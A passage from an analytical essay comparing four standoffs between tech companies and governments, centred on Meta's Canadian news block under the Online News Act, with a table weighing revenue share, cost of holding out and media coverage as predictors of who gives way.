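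According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), an unnamed official told Politico that the two sides had come close to a deal over the summer. In exchange for an exemption from the act, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the body that distributes Google's money. The proposal was part of wider trade talks, which collapsed in August. According to Geist's *Culture Off the Table?* (2026), digital policy does not seem to have been a major cause of the collapse.

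The culture minister, Marc Miller, wouldn't discuss the talks. He had already said that this act and a related one on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped", according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). The blog, which is very critical of Meta, points out that the company would pay nothing under the act and could choose which publishers to do business with. The head of a publishers' association told the blog he was confident the deal was only a rumour.

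Meta says it hopes to restore news by the end of 2026 through a trade agreement. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, suspects that this statement is itself a way to pressure the government. On 2 December, Unifor's president urged Miller to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

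According to reports that rely on one anonymous official, the Canadian government was preparing to give up its main demand in private, after most of the public had lost interest or had never noticed. If they are right, this fits Culpepper's idea of quiet politics well, but American trade pressure could have produced the same offer even during heavy media coverage.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Google in China | X in Brazil | Meta in Australia | Meta in Canada |
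|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of standoff | 69 days in 2010 | 39 days in 2024 | 8 days in 2021 | 40 months so far |
| Country's share of revenue | 1–2% (analysts' estimates) | Unpublished; about 4% of users | 0.6% | 2.3% in 2023, 2.0% in 2025 |
| Cost of holding out | Part of its Chinese revenue and most of the growth | All Brazilian revenue, plus fines | Little, over so short a time | Little that anyone can detect |
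| Terms | Google moved search to Hong Kong and stopped censoring it | X blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid the fines | The government softened the law; Facebook restored news and signed deals | None yet |
| Who moved | Google left; China kept its rules | X | Both | Neither officially; the government reportedly came close |

A country's share of a company's revenue is a poor guide to whether the company will settle. Canada accounted for about four times as much of Meta's revenue as Australia did, yet Meta settled in Australia within days and has held out in Canada for more than three years.

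The money a company loses by refusing explains the outcomes better. X gave way in Brazil, where it was losing all its revenue and paying fines, while Meta held out in Canada, where it was losing almost nothing. Google is the exception, because it accepted a real loss in China. But complying would have meant censoring its main product indefinitely, in a country from which hackers had just attacked it, whereas X had to block some accounts. What a company must give up to comply seems to matter as much as what it loses by refusing.

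News coverage is the worst predictor of the outcome in these disputes. X gave way and Facebook compromised while much of the world was paying attention, and Meta has kept up its Canadian news block with hardly any public attention. Google's Dragonfly project was the only case in which the outcome closely tracked the coverage.

### What four cases cannot show

None of these companies had more than about 4% of its business at stake, so the cases can't show what happens when a company has much more to lose. Apple made about a fifth of its sales in Greater China in 2017. When the government told it that year to remove VPN apps from its Chinese app store, Apple said it would rather not but removed them, so there was no standoff to study. If companies with a lot at stake usually comply at once, the known disputes will make revenue look less important than it is.

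The revenue figures are also hard to compare. Meta's Canadian number depends on its advertisers' addresses, Google's is a guess by outsiders, and X's is a count of users.

The cases aren't independent. Two involved Meta, which knew by 2023 that pulling the news had won it concessions in Australia. Other countries were considering similar laws, so in Canada Meta was also protecting its interests elsewhere. The disputes also differ in who made the demand (a judge, a legislature or a one-party state) and in how stubborn the people in charge were. There are more possible explanations than cases, so nearly any theory can fit them.

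One of the four disputes, Meta's in Canada, is unresolved. If a trade agreement exempts Meta from the Online News Act, the company will have outlasted the government. If a future Canadian government copies Australia's levy instead, blocking news will no longer save Meta any money.
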